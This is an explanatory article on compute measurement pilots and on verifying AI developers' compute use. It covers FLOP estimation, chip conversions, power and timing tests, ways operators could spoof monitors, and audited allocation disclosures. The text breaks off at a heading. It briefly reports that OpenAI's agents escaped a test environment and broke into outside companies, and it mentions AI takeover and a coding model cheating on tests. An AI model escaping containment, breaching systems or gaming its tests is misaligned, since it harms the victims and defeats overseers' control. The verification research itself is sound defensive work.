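# Compute Measurement Pilots for AI Governance and the Verification Work Behind Them

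## What a compute measurement pilot is and why it is proposed

A compute measurement pilot tests whether outsiders can check how much computing power an AI developer or a country uses, and for what, before any binding rule depends on those checks. The phrase describes a type of project, not a single programme. In one version, an AI company records how it uses its computing power and opens those records to an outside auditor. In another, engineers fit a rack of AI servers with recording equipment and test whether its operator could fool them. Rival states could also try out measuring equipment together, as American and Soviet scientists did at each other's nuclear test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

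AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers install by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" means the processing capacity of such chips, or the amount of it used over a period. Training creates or changes a model by using the chips to process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer. A workload is any job run on AI chips, from a small experiment to a training run lasting months.

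In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party whose compute is examined, and the verifier is the party that examines it. The prover may be a company and the verifier an auditor. Under a treaty, the prover could be a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The prover declares its chips and workloads, and the verifier has to find out whether the declaration is true and complete. The prover will also want to keep its weights, code and data secret, so it can't simply hand everything over to the verifier.

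A pilot is a step between a laboratory result and a working inspection regime. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a GPU drew while idle, training and running inference. A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work (idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows containing prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. However, an operator can corrupt the monitor by slipping some training into the original recording of permitted work, and the monitor may then miss hidden training.

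A month earlier, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) had reported a less encouraging result about a related signal. It calculated how much hidden computation a record of power draw cannot rule out. In the worst case, on Nvidia A100 chips, this was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It fell to 0.059 times under the tightest restrictions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work. The two findings are compatible, since recognising training under five known disguises is easier than bounding what an adversary could hide with any schedule. But each concerns only one component of verification. Neither settles who installs the sensor, who guards the recording, or what happens when an alarm sounds in a hall of several thousand chips and the operator blames a fault. A pilot has to address such questions because it combines the components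 into a procedure and applies it to a prover with secrets to protect.

An inspection regime needs more than a pilot does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement methods, divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms. A pilot tests the mechanisms before anyone is bound by the rules, so a failure would mean lost money and some embarrassment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, puts pilots first. Skilled teams would then attack the equipment, perhaps in an international competition or through intelligence agencies, before anyone manufactured and adopted it at scale.

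### Why compute is the thing to measure

Baker and colleagues conclude that a verifier can account for compute less intrusively than for electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has countless other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little physical space. A verifier can count chips, and the most advanced models need a great many of them. The RAND paper sets "large-scale" use at thousands of high-end chips running for several months. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a regulator can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts and verify it afterwards. Because large training runs are expensive, a rule based on compute can also leave universities and small companies alone.

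Advocates also point out that compute is in few hands. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half. Perfect accounts from all five would therefore have missed most of the world's AI compute at that date, although Epoch AI thinks the top developers' share may grow greatly within a few years.

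Counting chips is also not enough, because the same rack can serve customers in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contrasts compute with the fissile material in nuclear weapons, which has far fewer legitimate uses. The pilots therefore try to measure what compute is used for as well as how much of it there is.

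The amount of compute used to train a model does not show how dangerous it is. Training methods differ in how much capability they yield per unit of compute, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains, so two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in what they can do. Assessing the danger requires testing the models themselves.

### The four parts of the task

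Baker and colleagues adapted a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material and applied it to AI. Their division follows from the ways a prover could cheat. It could lie about a workload, for instance by reporting a training run as customer service. It could report the workload honestly and hope the verifier overlooks a breach, such as a missing approval. It could run something undeclared on chips the verifier knows about. Or it could build a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

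To close off these routes, the verifier has to establish that declared uses are reported accurately, that those uses have the properties the rule requires, that known data centres are fully accounted for, and that no hidden ones exist. If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can remain, though small ones might. A prover could also spread a violation over several categories so that each portion stays below the limit. The RAND paper suggests adding a safety margin to catch this, such as checking each category down to half the size that would count as a violation overall.

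A verification system is roughly as likely to detect cheating as its weakest part, because a prover choosing a single route will take the one with the lowest chance of detection. If the parts have detection probabilities p₁ to p₄, the overall probability is roughly min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). For example, if checks on declared workloads catch 95 per cent of lies and searches find 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the overall figure is about 30 per cent, and better workload checks will not raise it. A successful pilot is therefore evidence only about the parts it tested, and the three kinds of pilot cover the task unevenly.

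| Claim to verify | Audited company accounts | Instrumented racks | Joint exercises between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | Yes, by broad category of use | Yes, for individual workloads | Yes, with equipment both sides accept |
| Declared uses have the required properties | Only if the rule limits how compute is divided | Not directly | Only if the states agree on a rule to test |
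| Known data centres are fully accounted for | Yes, across the company | Only for the rack under test | Yes, at the chosen site |
| No hidden data centres exist | In part, for chips the company owns or rents | No | Only if the exercise includes a search |

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the accounts in the second column verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). Under Lifland's proposal, auditors confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that none is in use outside their view. The second task is much harder because it has to cover everything from idle-looking chips in a known building to chips rented under another name.

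The *Fingerprinting* paper gives a fair idea of what measurements at the rack level can cover. Its method records a cluster's traffic, which can help check whether declarations are accurate and whether the accounting is complete. The recordings also provide raw evidence for later checks on whether a workload was allowed. In a small trial of such later checks, according to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chip features that let several parties compute on shared data without seeing it.

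Joint exercises are the least developed of the three. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. This is still some way short of an exercise in which delegations from both countries examine the same servers.

### Where the idea came from

In April 2020, a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, with Miles Brundage as lead author. The paper proposed ways to use institutions, software and hardware so that outsiders could check AI developers' claims instead of taking them on trust. One recommendation was close to a compute measurement pilot: an AI lab should measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail and report whether others could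 adopt the method.

Yonadav Shavit turned the general idea into a monitoring scheme in 2023. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the weights they were training, developers would keep records that let a verifier check those snapshots against the declared training run, and monitoring the chip supply would stop anyone from building an untracked stock. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods of verifying international AI agreements, ranging from satellite images and energy monitoring to data centre inspections and reports from the chips.

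Longer studies followed in 2025, including the RAND paper and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford. Work on actual equipment lagged behind the surveys. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. They identified grants totalling $4.1 million in 2024, with a further $2–10 million expected. The field has grown since. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, records more than 100 researchers and engineers at a verification meeting in May 2026.

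### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. One tally, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), put the signatories at about 4 per cent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation.

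The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research behind their successors. They wanted slowing down to be an option, because competition discourages any company or country from doing it alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The request was more pressing because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts.

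The letter does not mention compute, auditors or pilots, but the problem of trust connects it to them. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) think that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party that can confirm everyone has slowed. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same problem between states, asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Reliable measurement of both countries' compute would partly answer that question. It would not address another complaint made that week, that large companies favour safety rules that keep smaller competitors out.

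The engineering firm Amodo and the start-up Lucid Computing argued directly for trials in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Both are building test racks and stand to gain from demand for them, but the argument about timing does not depend on their claims. Baker and colleagues had judged a year earlier that provers could probably get around the technical methods until much more research and testing was done. A government that waits for a crisis before starting trials would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and its intelligence services until those methods were ready.

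Some of the companies have since taken small steps towards outside checks. In September, Anthropic published figures on its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said that independent evaluators would monitor measures of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) records that by mid-October the company had signed a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and had begun giving staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. The same announcement lists compute among the information too commercially sensitive to publish in full, so an auditor of compute accounts would have to vouch for figures that the public cannot see.

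## Turning chips and hours into a measured quantity

An auditor has to know how a company arrived at its compute figures before vouching for them. There are two ways to measure a single training run: calculate how much arithmetic the model's training required, or estimate how much arithmetic the chips carried out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of AI developers, treats both methods as valid and the first as more precise.

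### Two routes to one number

The first route needs the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and the number of tokens, the fragments of words that make up the training text. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much again. That makes six operations:

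training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and for these the formula should use the number of active parameters. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, using the total overstates the compute by a factor of about eight.

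The second route multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. No large job sustains that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run above would take about 12.6 million GPU-hours, or 32 days on 16,384 chips.

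A verifier would often have to work in the opposite direction, from hours to operations, and the estimate then depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The same 12.6 million GPU-hours amount to 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 2.25 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. If a rule set its limit at 2 × 10²⁵, a verifier could not tell from the chip records alone whether the developer had complied. The Forum's version of the hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed, which gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ here. This is a safe upper bound, but it is two and a half times the true figure.

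The H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same hours at 40 per cent utilisation yield 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The Forum recommends counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, so the verifier has to find out which precision the job used.

The two routes are most useful together. If a company declares the model and the verifier can count the GPU-hours, dividing one result by the other gives the utilisation the company must have achieved. Suppose it claims 40 per cent but reached 50. The declared run would then have needed only 10.1 million GPU-hours, leaving 2.5 million for other work, enough for another 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A pilot should therefore measure utilisation by running known jobs on the prover's own machines.

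### What belongs in the total

As LawAI points out, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. These estimates can leave out three large uses of compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The model may generate a lot of text in the process, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of the six needed for training, because generating text doesn't adjust the weights. Generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, takes the same two operations. According to Epoch AI, generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, although this is an extreme case. If the model that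 wrote the data ran on another company's chips, even a perfect record of the developer's own hardware will omit that compute.

The formula also misses failed and abandoned runs because it describes only the final model. A count of all the hours on a cluster includes them, along with crashes and restarts. The Forum would exclude discarded branches and recomputation, in which developers repeat part of a calculation to save memory. Repeating the whole first pass would raise the arithmetic from six operations to eight, so a hardware count could exceed the Forum's figure by a third even with honest reporting. The EU AI Act is broader and counts compute from all activities intended to improve a model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

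Which compute to count depends on the purpose of the rule. A threshold that decides which models need safety tests can reasonably exclude a training branch that contributed nothing to the finished model. An agreement to slow AI research needs to include failed experiments, because they are a large part of research. GPU-hours suit such an agreement better, since they cover everything that occupied the chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes that companies log every workload in GPU-hours and separately estimate how much of their compute sat idle.

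### Converting one chip into another

A new chip can do as much computation in an hour as an old one does in several, so a company-wide total needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, where an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s.

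A verifier that has only electricity readings might weight chips by the power they need instead of by peak speed. Epoch AI puts that power, including a share of the surrounding equipment, at 1,453 watts for an H100, 2,090 for a GB200 and about 871 for a Trainium2. The table applies both weightings to a hypothetical company with 100,000 chips of each type.

| Chips | H100-equivalents by 8-bit peak speed | H100-equivalents by power |
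|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 GB200s | 253,000 | 144,000 |
| 100,000 Trainium2s | 66,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 419,000 | 304,000 |

If this company trained models on its GB200s and served customers with everything else, training would account for 60 per cent of its compute by the first ratio and 47 per cent by the second. Under a rule capping training at half of compute, the company would comply only if the second ratio were used.

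Even two measures of peak speed can give different conversion ratios. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov points out that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, while older chips are usually twice as fast. A Rubin chip therefore counts as 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents under an 8-bit definition as under a 16-bit one. No ratio is correct for every workload, since some depend more on memory than on arithmetic. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios with their totals. Fixing the ratios before a pilot begins would also stop a company from picking the most flattering ones afterwards.

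### Scheduler logs and on-chip counters

The cheapest way to measure compute is to use the log from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, because every large operator already has one. The log shows who reserved which chips and for how long, and multiplying chips by hours gives GPU-hours. But a reserved chip may sit idle, and a job started outside the scheduler leaves no entry. The operator also writes the log and chooses the job names, so an outsider needs independent evidence that the log is complete.

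Counters on the chip give a closer view. Nvidia's management software reports a GPU's temperature, clock speed, power draw, memory use and data traffic with the server. It also reports "utilisation", the share of time during which any program was running on the chip. A job can show 100 per cent utilisation while achieving a small fraction of peak speed, so using that reading in the hardware formula would overstate the compute.

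The counters can nevertheless help identify the type of job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled them once a second and identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across different hardware, without access to the model or its data. That result assumes an honest operator. The readings pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest one could forge them or replay an old recording.

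Current hardware offers no easy remedy either. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that even the H100 lacks a log that its owner cannot alter. Its confidential-computing mode protects data while the chip processes it, but Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from that protection, and researchers have already broken the mode at low cost.

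### Power draw

Electricity use is harder to fake than a software counter, provided the verifier controls the meter. A sensor on the chip reports through the operator's software, but the verifier can own a clamp around the supply cable. A meter for the whole building also picks up cooling and lighting. All three measure energy, which does not convert neatly into operations. Chips draw power while waiting for data, and an operator could run pointless calculations to establish a high "normal" level, then replace them with hidden training. This is partly why the worst-case bound that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated from power records was so loose.

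Power figures are more useful for estimating how much hardware a company has. OpenAI estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the company's chips matched the mix Nvidia had been selling, divided the power by the watts each type needs, and converted the result to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is about what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI gives a 10 per cent chance that it includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips.

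A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion was close, at 1.64 million. The two methods were further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Outsiders can evidently get the scale of a company's compute right without entering a data centre. But the lower bound for 2025 is 490,000 H100-equivalents below the central estimate. If that many chips could work on one job at 40 per cent utilisation, they would finish the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 26 hours. These estimates can check a company's declared total but are far too coarse to reveal a hidden training run.

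### Timing and memory tests

The verifier can also give a chip something to do and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues tested whether this works when neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. The logic is that a chip busy with other work will respond more slowly, much like a person who is asked to do sums while writing a letter. They built four tests:

- **A search puzzle.** The chip tries large numbers of inputs until one produces a result below a set target. Solution times vary by luck, so the verifier needs many rounds.
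- **A sequential puzzle.** The chip performs a long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before. Times are much more predictable.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This occupies the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
- **A memory test.** The verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's fast memory. At unpredictable moments it sends a fresh random number, and the chip has to combine the number with the stored block and return the result.

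The first two ran on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, and the other two on an H100. In the search puzzle, a language model occupying about 2 GB of the T4's memory caused a moderate delay, and one occupying about 9 GB caused a longer delay. The memory test gave the clearest signal. With a 60 GB block on the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory than when it was on the GPU. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block off the GPU, and the resulting delay made this detectable.

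The three puzzles run continuously, and over a ten-minute trial they increased memory use and power draw. The search and sequential puzzles also noticeably slowed the language model sharing the chip. The memory test, which runs at random intervals of up to two minutes, had a negligible effect on power and speed, but its block takes up three-quarters of the 80 GB of memory that an H100 usually has. The test so far looks better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle than to chips busy with a declared training run.

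In these tests the verifier chooses the puzzle and times the answer, which is an advantage over counters, but the operator still controls the chip and possibly the network in between. Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic. It identifies only the model of GPU, so an operator could send the puzzle to an identical spare chip while the one under test did something else. They accept that possibility, but it would undermine compute accounting unless the verifier tested every chip at the same moment. The study also sets no threshold for a suspicious delay and gives no rates of false alarms or missed violations, so it is not yet possible to say how often an inspector would accuse an honest operator. A slow answer shows that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers.

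### Testing the instruments on known jobs

To calculate error rates, researchers need recordings from large jobs of known type. AI companies run such jobs but are unlikely to share labelled records of them. Independent researchers can label their own jobs, but those jobs are too small. A proposed open compute verification observatory would collect labelled recordings on publicly funded clusters. The suggested starting point is Switzerland's Alps machine, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, because its operators used it to train Apertus, a model with public weights and training data.

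Participating clusters would publish their counter readings, labelled as training, inference or work unrelated to AI. Researchers could then compare detection methods on the same data and try to defeat them. Power sensors, electromagnetic probes and network taps could follow. The inspiration is Galmon, a volunteer network that began tracking Europe's Galileo navigation satellites after an outage of about a week in 2019.

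That comparison also shows the plan's limits. Satellites broadcast to everyone and nobody was trying to deceive the volunteers, but a data centre has to agree to release its readings and may have reasons to falsify them. The clusters that volunteer will also be the ones nobody is worried about. An observatory could measure how often an instrument raises false alarms on honest work, which is useful to know and currently unknown. Measuring how often it misses dishonest work would require paying people to try to cheat. A company might also use its participation to argue against binding checks.

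### What an exact total would still leave open

Even an exact measurement of a run's compute would be a poor guide to what the model could do. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of recent capability gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as backslashN notes.

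Outsiders had generally guessed too high. In the same discussion, Nesov halved an earlier compute estimate for one group of Claude models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, after changing the assumptions about precision, utilisation and the amount of training text.

The disclosure has direct consequences for compute thresholds. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models, and that because regulation relied on it, the rules did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

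A lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Older research cited by LawAI found that it doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year. At those rates, a developer could match the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model a year later with 3 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the stricter threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating thresholds and combining them with other metrics.

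Epoch AI doubts that updating the number is enough, because the kinds of training are also changing. OpenAI's o1 was apparently built on GPT-4o, and its extra training probably used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. With that training and more time to reason, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A rule that counts only the small model's training would leave out the larger model's training, which produced most of the small model's ability.

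Some of a model's capability depends on how much compute users have when they run it, which a measure of training compute leaves out. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, shows that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute during the test.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pacing development partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as does a count of pretraining compute.

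For verification, the more serious worry is that clusters too small to monitor may become able to train dangerous models. backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By the hardware formula, a three-month run at 40 per cent utilisation needs about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and about 3,200 to reach 10²⁵. A cluster of 3,200 is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues' verification plan is meant to cover, and a few more years of algorithmic progress could take comparable models below that range.

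Compute totals remain useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, partly because they can be compared between companies. Epoch AI supports this use and expects the biggest spenders to keep producing the most capable models. It also suggests regulating whole organisations, which avoids having to decide which operations belong to which model.

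## Company accounts of compute use, checked by auditors

A rule that covers a whole organisation requires an account of everything the organisation's chips did. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen set out step by step how a company could produce one. Their method puts into practice the verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) that Lifland had proposed a week earlier. All three write for the AI Futures Project. Dean and Larsen want companies to use the accounts to prove that they are slowing down by moving compute from capabilities research, which makes models more capable, to serving customers and safety research. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

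### From a job log to a published table

The company starts by logging every workload in a database. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of workload | Who ran it | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A named owner | Code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
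| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript if the company keeps one, and whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal access key | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | A named owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript if the company keeps one, and the workloads under watch |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start jobs themselves. If an employee asks an agent for help and the agent launches a training experiment, the log should connect the request to the experiment. Transcripts are incomplete because some customers use the models on condition that the company keeps no record of the conversation. For those conversations, the auditor sees only which model ran, for whom, and how many tokens it handled.

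The company then converts the hours to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrative entries, a research job took 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. Converting by peak 8-bit speed gives about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours, while converting by power gives 138,000. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

Idle chips need a separate estimate. They include spares that the company keeps running in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks that have not yet entered service. A job log has no entries for them, so the obvious method is subtraction:

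idle share = 1 − logged GPU-hours ÷ (chips × hours in the period)

A fleet of 100,000 identical chips can supply 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million of them, about 7 per cent of the fleet's capacity was either idle or used for unlogged work, and an auditor can't tell which from the totals alone. The memory test that Monfared and colleagues tried on an H100 could help distinguish the two.

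Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that look for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
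| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Counted as capabilities** | **64 + 2 = 66%** | **19 + 1 = 20%** |

Dean and Larsen describe the traffic used for training as part of customer service, but the first column adds up to 100 only if the 2 per cent is counted separately from the 19. The 1 per cent in the second column is their total of 20 minus the 19 for research. None of these figures describes a real company.

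The cap they discuss is lower, at 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that imposing it from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also doesn't limit a company's total compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew between 3.2 and 4.5 times during 2025. A company growing at that rate could cut capabilities work from 66 to 15 per cent of its compute and, a year later, be using between about 73 and 102 per cent as much compute for that work as before the cut. This would still be far less than it would have used without the cap, but anyone reading the accounts would need the company's total compute as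 well as the percentages.

### Publishing the figures

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Besides the allocation, each report would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. The interval between reports matters if AI development is speeding up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) doubts that regular reports will be enough and wonders what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

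The company's report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had labelled as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the compute under that label went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If 2 per cent did, the chance would be 45 per cent for one report and about 91 per cent over four, provided the company drew a fresh sample each time. These odds assume that the descriptions are honest and that someone outside the company can recognise capabilities research from them.

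The consequences of misreporting depend on the channel a company uses to report its compute use. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, then move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect liability to work partly because a chief executive and board who are answerable for the figures will want to check them first.

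Financial reporting is still far from providing what an auditor of compute accounts would need, as Anthropic's preparations to sell shares show. According to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 was the first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances. But Anthropic had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or disclosed how much it pays each of them. Those contracts would be valuable to an auditor because each supplier has its own copy. If Anthropic's log accounted for fewer GPU-hours than the three suppliers had billed, the auditor would know that something was missing. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more disclosure, though their concern is with investors.

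### What counts as capabilities work

The hardest step is sorting jobs by type. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. This clearly includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing or filtering training data, and running models internally to help with any of these. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

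In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to supply a definition that a law or voluntary pledge could use. They set three criteria. Restricting the activities that the definition covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still have this effect when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

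Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would easily meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject this definition because they think a company under a cap should be able to use its remaining compute for safety, and because public access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore make exceptions, including for narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would drop one or both if auditors found them too hard to apply. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work go uncounted.

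Customer conversations are one borderline case, because compute used to answer a customer's question also produces training data if the company later trains on the answer. Dean and Larsen count conversations used for training as capabilities work, even if the company paraphrases them first. That is sensible, but the company may decide to train on a conversation months after it took place. It would then have to correct old accounts or charge the compute to the period in which the training happened.

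Research that serves both safety and capabilities is harder to classify. For example, a team might look for ways to stop a coding model from cheating on its tests, which would make the model both more trustworthy and better at writing code. Dean and Larsen's rule would count this as capabilities work, as would the preference for over-counting. The team would have to compete for compute under the 15 per cent cap with colleagues training the next model, and might well lose. A looser rule would protect the team, but it would give every other team a reason to describe its work as safety research.

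Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for the accounts, because these activities barely change the percentages. It is a bolder assumption when estimating the pace of AI, because an experiment that uses little compute can produce a valuable idea, and much of the recent improvement in models came from better algorithms.

A pilot could test the criterion about expert agreement without having to catch anyone cheating. Two audit teams could separately classify the same few hundred real jobs and compare their answers. If they disagreed over jobs that used a tenth of the compute, no cap could be enforced more precisely than that. The test would also show which categories they disagreed about, which may matter more than the number of disagreements. In the reallocated example, customer service takes 51 per cent of compute and other research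 takes 11 per cent. An error over a tenth of the customer service compute would shift the total by 5 percentage points, more than an error over a third of the other research compute, which would shift it by less than 4.

### How far the accounts could be wrong

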